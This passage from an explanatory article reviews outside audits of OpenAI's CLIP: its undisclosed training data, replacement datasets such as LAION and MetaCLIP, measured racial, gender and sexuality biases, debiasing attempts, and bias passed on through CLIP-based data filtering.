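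People whose photographs OpenAI may have used have a similar problem. European law gives them a right to request their data from a company, but Hintersdorf and colleagues doubt that companies would search such huge collections properly. They suggest that a person instead use their test, by giving CLIP photographs of themselves and checking whether it picks their name. A correct answer would be good evidence that the person was in the data, but a wrong one would prove little, because the test missed about two in five people with 25 to 50 images in the larger dataset.

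In *Multimodal datasets* (2021), Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe criticised the training of models like CLIP on opaque datasets such as WebImageText. They then examined LAION-400M, a public dataset of the same size, and found pornography, images of rape and racist slurs. LAION collected its data differently, so these findings don't establish that WebImageText contained the same material. Checking would have required access to the dataset, which nobody outside OpenAI had.

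LAION-400M was one of several attempts to replace the data OpenAI withheld. A ViT-L/14 model trained on it scored 72.8% on ImageNet, compared with about 75.5% for OpenAI's. Wortsman reports that by January 2023 a larger model trained on two billion LAION pairs had reached 80.1%, compared with 76.2% for OpenAI's best version. Withholding the data therefore delayed competitors by about two years at most. LAION still depended partly on OpenAI, because it had used OpenAI's CLIP to select the pairs.

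Xu and colleagues at Meta followed OpenAI's published method more closely in *Demystifying CLIP Data* (2023). They built a similar list of search terms, matched them against text from Common Crawl and applied the same limit on pairs per term, without using CLIP as a filter. Their model, MetaCLIP, reached 70.8% accuracy on ImageNet with 400 million pairs, compared with 68.3% for OpenAI's model of the same size.

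That makes MetaCLIP a good substitute in general image classification, but it doesn't reliably show which people were in OpenAI's data. In Rubab and colleagues' celebrity test, OpenAI's ViT-B/32 beat the MetaCLIP model of the same design by almost 19 percentage points. One likely reason is that OpenAI's dataset contained more captioned pictures of those celebrities, though only OpenAI can check this.

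## What outside audits found

Because OpenAI released CLIP's weights, outsiders could run their own tests. In the largest recent ones, researchers looked for the source of the bias. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) compared 131 CLIP-type models in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* and found that the choice of training data predicted their bias, while size and architecture did not. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) found in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* that the pictures and captions in a public dataset predicted much of the gender bias in models trained on it. Earlier auditors checked whether OpenAI's results held for other faces and labels, and looked for harms its tests had missed.

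### Repeating OpenAI's tests

In OpenAI's denigration test, CLIP gave non-human labels to Black people most often. *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models* (Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern with very different faces and labels. The Meta researchers used videos of 5,567 people from seven countries who had stated their own age and gender. They compared each face with the 1,000 ImageNet labels plus "people" and "face", and counted the result as harmful if most of the five best matches came from a list of 18 primates, "pig" and "cockroach".

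Outside auditors tested the ViT-B/16, ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 versions of CLIP, apparently with OpenAI's weights, and a later image-and-text model called BLIP-2. On average, the models gave harmful results 72.9% of the time for people with the darkest skin type, compared with 21.6% for people with lighter skin. The rate for the darkest skin type was about three times the rate for lighter skin in CLIP and nearly seven times in BLIP-2, even though BLIP-2 does better on standard vision tests. CLIP's ViT-B/32 version gave harmful results for 57.5% of cisgender women, 39.8% of non-binary people and 27.5% of cisgender men, while BLIP-2's rate was higher for men than for women.

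The rates are so high partly because hardly any of the 1,002 labels described a person. The gap between skin tones is harder to explain this way, because everyone's face was compared with the same labels. None of those labels named a race, so the poorly fitting "White" label could not distort the comparison. Bad lighting or an odd pose in one clip probably doesn't explain all the harmful results either, because 245 people got them in every one of their videos.

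Abeba Birhane and colleagues stayed closer to OpenAI's test in *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023). They used the Chicago Face Database, which has standardised photographs of 597 people who identified their own race and gender. They kept OpenAI's seven demeaning labels but replaced its 14 race-gender labels with a single one, "human being". These are the results for three models with the ViT-L/14 design, of which only the first is OpenAI's:

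| Training data | All faces labelled "human being" | Black men labelled "criminal" | Black women labelled "criminal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's WebImageText | 13.4% | 20.4% | 22.1% |
| LAION-400M | 18.6% | 14.0% | 21.2% |
| LAION-2B | 9.4% | 77.4% | 41.3% |

OpenAI's model gave almost 87% of these people a demeaning label, far more than in OpenAI's own test. The change of labels probably explains much of the increase. The only harmless label was "human being", which was a poor match because people rarely caption portraits that way. The table leaves out White people's rates, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI's model treated Black people worse.

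Birhane and colleagues looked at race more closely in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, which covers 14 models trained on LAION's data and no OpenAI models. With the ViT-L/14 design, increasing the training data from 400 million to two billion image-text pairs raised the share of Black men labelled "criminal" from 12.4% to 77.4%, and of White men from 8.1% to 61.3%. With the smaller ViT-B/32, the same increase lowered the share from 99.5% to 79.6% for Black men and from 89.3% to 33.3% for White men, which widened the gap between them from 10 percentage points to 46.

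The researchers warn that someone could easily reverse such results by choosing different labels, such as a synonym for "human being". They defend their findings by saying that they made the most standard choices they could and still found harm. This is reasonable evidence that harm is easy to produce, but it gives little reason to trust any particular percentage.

*DataComp* (2023), a project for comparing training datasets, repeated OpenAI's label test on its own CLIP-type models and got a much better result. The models gave non-human labels to at most 0.1% of the faces in any group, but those trained on images with blurred faces labelled 20.7% of Black males in FairFace as female. *DataComp* also scored race only as White or non-White, citing the FairFace paper, which makes it more likely that OpenAI did the same.

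### What OpenAI's tests missed

Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, reversed the test by starting with a phrase and finding the faces CLIP matched to it most closely, rather than starting with a face and finding the best label. They used 374 words on topics such as crime, religion, work and appearance. For each word, they ranked FairFace photographs by their similarity to a phrase such as "a photo of a terrorist" and counted the people of each race and gender in the top 100.

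FairFace is roughly balanced, so an unbiased model should return a roughly even mix. The researchers measured evenness with normalised entropy, which is −Σ *p* log *p* divided by log *G*, where *p* is each group's share of the 100 faces and *G* is the number of groups. An even split between men and women scores 1, a 90–10 split scores 0.47, and 100 faces of one gender score 0.

The four models tested included OpenAI's ViT-B/32, which associated "terrorist" and "barbaric" much more strongly with Middle Eastern men than with other groups, and "ambitious" and "rich" with East Asians. Across the four models, gender bias was greatest for occupations, while racial bias was greatest for religion, politics and education. In OpenAI's own test, the crime labels did not include "terrorist", and CLIP gave crime labels to Middle Eastern people less often than to White people.

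Searching for faces avoids the forced choice in OpenAI's test. Each search uses only one phrase, so a face can't rank highly for "terrorist" just because "White man" describes it badly. But the search must still return 100 faces, even if none is a good match, and some groups' faces may score higher regardless of the phrase.

*Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024) found that in OpenAI's ViT-B/32, Asian women's faces had a higher similarity with neutral phrases such as "a photo of a person" than other groups' faces did, and Black men's faces had a lower one. The researchers therefore subtracted each face's similarity with the neutral phrase from its similarity with the phrase being tested. To use invented numbers, a face with a similarity of 0.25 with "a photo of a friendly person" and 0.24 with "a photo of a person" would score 0.01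 for "friendly".

Hausladen and colleagues also controlled for differences between faces. In ordinary photographs, one group may smile more than another, so researchers could mistake CLIP's response to smiling for a response to gender or race. The study used 18,000 computer-generated faces that varied one attribute at a time, such as age, smiling, lighting or head direction. Each starting face had Asian, Black and White versions of both genders, which were otherwise as alike as possible.

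Smiling changed CLIP's scores more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age did. Black women's faces had the lowest scores of any group on seven of the eight sets of traits, including warmth and competence, when they frowned, but the highest score for competence when they smiled most. Their competence scores also fell most steeply with age.

The age patterns for Black women were not apparent in FairFace or in another set of real photographs. Hausladen and colleagues think uncontrolled differences between real photographs hid them. This is plausible, but it also means the patterns may matter less in ordinary use. OpenAI's FairFace tests did not control for expression or lighting, so some of the differences between groups in those tests may come from how the people were photographed.

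Robert Wolfe and Aylin Caliskan reported in 2022 that CLIP treats White as the default race. They compared how well a face matched "a photo of a person" and the same phrase with the person's race added. Hausladen and colleagues repeated this comparison on ViT-B/32 and found that the neutral phrase was the better match for 54% of White faces in FairFace, but about 4% of Black and Asian ones. In the other set of real photographs, it was the better match for 33% of White faces and 3% to 4% of the others. This supports the explanation that so many White people got crime labels in OpenAI's test partly because the label "White" matched their photos weakly.

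FairFace has no labels for religion or sexuality, so OpenAI's tests on it could not cover either. In *MultiModal Bias* (2023), Janghorbani and de Melo tested CLIP's ViT-B/32 model on groups defined by these traits. Ghate and colleagues report that *MultiModal Bias* found CLIP tended to associate images representing homosexuality with words such as "vulgar", and images representing heterosexuality with words such as "blissful".

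### Where the bias comes from

Girrbach and colleagues used software to label the apparent gender and race of about 200 million people in LAION-400M. They then took more than 2,000 words for social roles and occupations, such as "sailor", and calculated how often pictures captioned with each word showed women rather than men, and how much more closely a model matched the word with women's faces than with men's.

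For a ViT-B/32 model trained on LAION-400M, a linear fit using the first number explained 57% to 71% of the variation in the second across words, depending on which pictures of people the researchers used to test the model. They found similar results for 11 other CLIP-type models. The rest of the variation may come from indirect associations between words or from the training process. The same analysis for race was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who were not White.

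Auditors did find racial differences in the LAION data itself. Among pictures whose captions contained crime words, Middle Eastern people's share was about three times their normal share, Black people's was 51% above normal, and White people's was 22% below normal. In OpenAI's denigration test, however, CLIP gave White people more crime labels than either of the other two groups. If OpenAI's data resembles LAION's, that ranking probably reflects the choice of labels more than what CLIP learned about crime.

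None of this is direct evidence about OpenAI's data. Some of the patterns in LAION-400M could even come from how CLIP scores image-text pairs, since LAION used those scores to select its data.

Ghate and colleagues could include all nine of OpenAI's versions because their method needs only the weights. They used embedding association tests, which measure whether a model places one group closer to pleasant things than another. For each picture or word *w* that represents a group, they calculated *s*(*w*), its average similarity to pleasant items minus its average similarity to unpleasant ones. The effect size is

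*d* = (mean *s* for group X − mean *s* for group Y) ÷ standard deviation of *s* over both groups.

A positive *d* means the bias runs in the direction usually found in people, for example that European Americans are closer to pleasant items than African Americans are. The researchers ran 26 such tests on each model and used a regression to separate the effect of the dataset from the effects of size and architecture.

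Models trained on OpenAI's data had effect sizes 0.351 higher than models trained on CC12M, a public dataset whose creators had replaced people's names with the word "person". The figures for LAION's data and MetaCLIP's were similar, at 0.333 and 0.314. Model size, architecture and the number of training pairs had no significant effect.

The comparison suggests that OpenAI's data was about as biased as is typical for its kind, but it can't show which pictures or captions were responsible. OpenAI also trained all nine of its versions with similar methods, so the figure of 0.351 would include the effects of those methods as well as those of the dataset.

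Another problem is that eight of the 26 tests compare flowers with insects or musical instruments with weapons, and associating flowers with pleasantness more than insects is harmless. These tests produced the largest effects, and models that scored higher on them also tended to perform better on ordinary vision tasks. A dataset could therefore look more biased in the regression partly because models trained on it are more capable.

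The audits differ on whether larger datasets help. Ghate and colleagues found no overall effect, while Birhane and colleagues found opposite effects in large and small models. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, found that the structure of models' first impressions of faces was more like that of humans when the models were trained on larger datasets. These studies measured different things, so they could all be right. None gives a developer reason to expect that more data will solve the problem, a conclusion also reflected in the title of a newer paper, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026).

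### Attempts to remove the bias

In 2022, Hugo Berg and colleagues developed a debiasing method that adds learned vectors to the user's text query so that results depend less on gender. Hamidieh and colleagues later tested a ViT-B/16 version of CLIP debiased this way. It had the least gender bias of the four models they tested, but the most racial bias. The debiased model associated "ambitious" and "rich" more strongly with White people than OpenAI's ViT-B/32 did, and "terrorist" more strongly with Middle Eastern men.

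Hamidieh and colleagues conclude that reducing one bias can increase another. Their comparison doesn't quite prove this, because the untreated model was ViT-B/32 and the treated one was ViT-B/16, so some of the difference could have existed before the treatment.

Further training has also had mixed results. *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (2025) describes an attempt to repeat a study that trained CLIP further on medical data. The extra training improved accuracy across racial, gender and ethnic groups but did not always improve two measures of fairness between them. Results also varied considerably between training runs, so the researchers found only weak support for the original claim.

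A more recent paper, *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026), looks at attention heads, the small components inside the model that combine information from different parts of a picture. If a few heads caused most of a bias, developers might be able to change only those.

### Bias passed on through filtering

CLIP can also affect people through models that other organisations train. DataComp, like LAION, used OpenAI's CLIP to choose which image-text pairs to keep. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) examined whose pictures this filtering removes. They took 12.8 million pairs that DataComp had collected from the web, scored them with OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and kept the best-matching 30%, as DataComp had done.

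When used to filter image-text pairs, CLIP removed those whose text contained words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" more often than those with other identity words. It kept 48% of pairs with English text, and tended to remove more of the text in languages that were already rare in the data. To study gender, the researchers ran Amazon's face analysis software on a sample and looked at about 11,000 pictures with one face. Before filtering, there were 42.1% more pictures of men than of women. Afterwards there were 63.9% more, because CLIP kept pictures of men at a rate 3.8 percentage points higher.

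Hong and colleagues call this "exclusion amplification" because a group that was already under-represented loses a larger share of its pictures. They also argue that filtering data for a deployed model is itself a deployed use of CLIP, which OpenAI's model card lists as out of scope.

To compare results by race, Hong and colleagues matched each face to the racial group in the Chicago Face Database that CLIP placed it closest to. The filter kept pictures in the Black group most often, followed by the Latino, White and Asian groups. In OpenAI's denigration test, by contrast, Black people had fared worst, with the highest rate of non-human labels, and East Asian people had fared best, with the lowest. A bias score from one task may therefore not predict which groups are disadvantaged in another.

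The filtered data gives a model fewer pictures of some groups to train on, but the study doesn't prove that CLIP removed those pictures because of who was in them. They may come from websites with worse captions, and a good filter should remove badly captioned pictures. The gender and race labels also came from software that makes mistakes.

It is less clear whether filtering with CLIP makes the next model more biased. In the regression by Ghate and colleagues, LAION's CLIP-filtered data had almost the same coefficient as MetaCLIP's data, which Meta selected without CLIP. The highest coefficient, 0.608, was for a dataset selected by a different neural network built for filtering.

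Image generators can inherit bias more directly when they use CLIP to interpret the user's text. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion models built this way reproduced biased first impressions of faces, and that in SDXL-Turbo, one of these models, the biases overlapped with racial bias.
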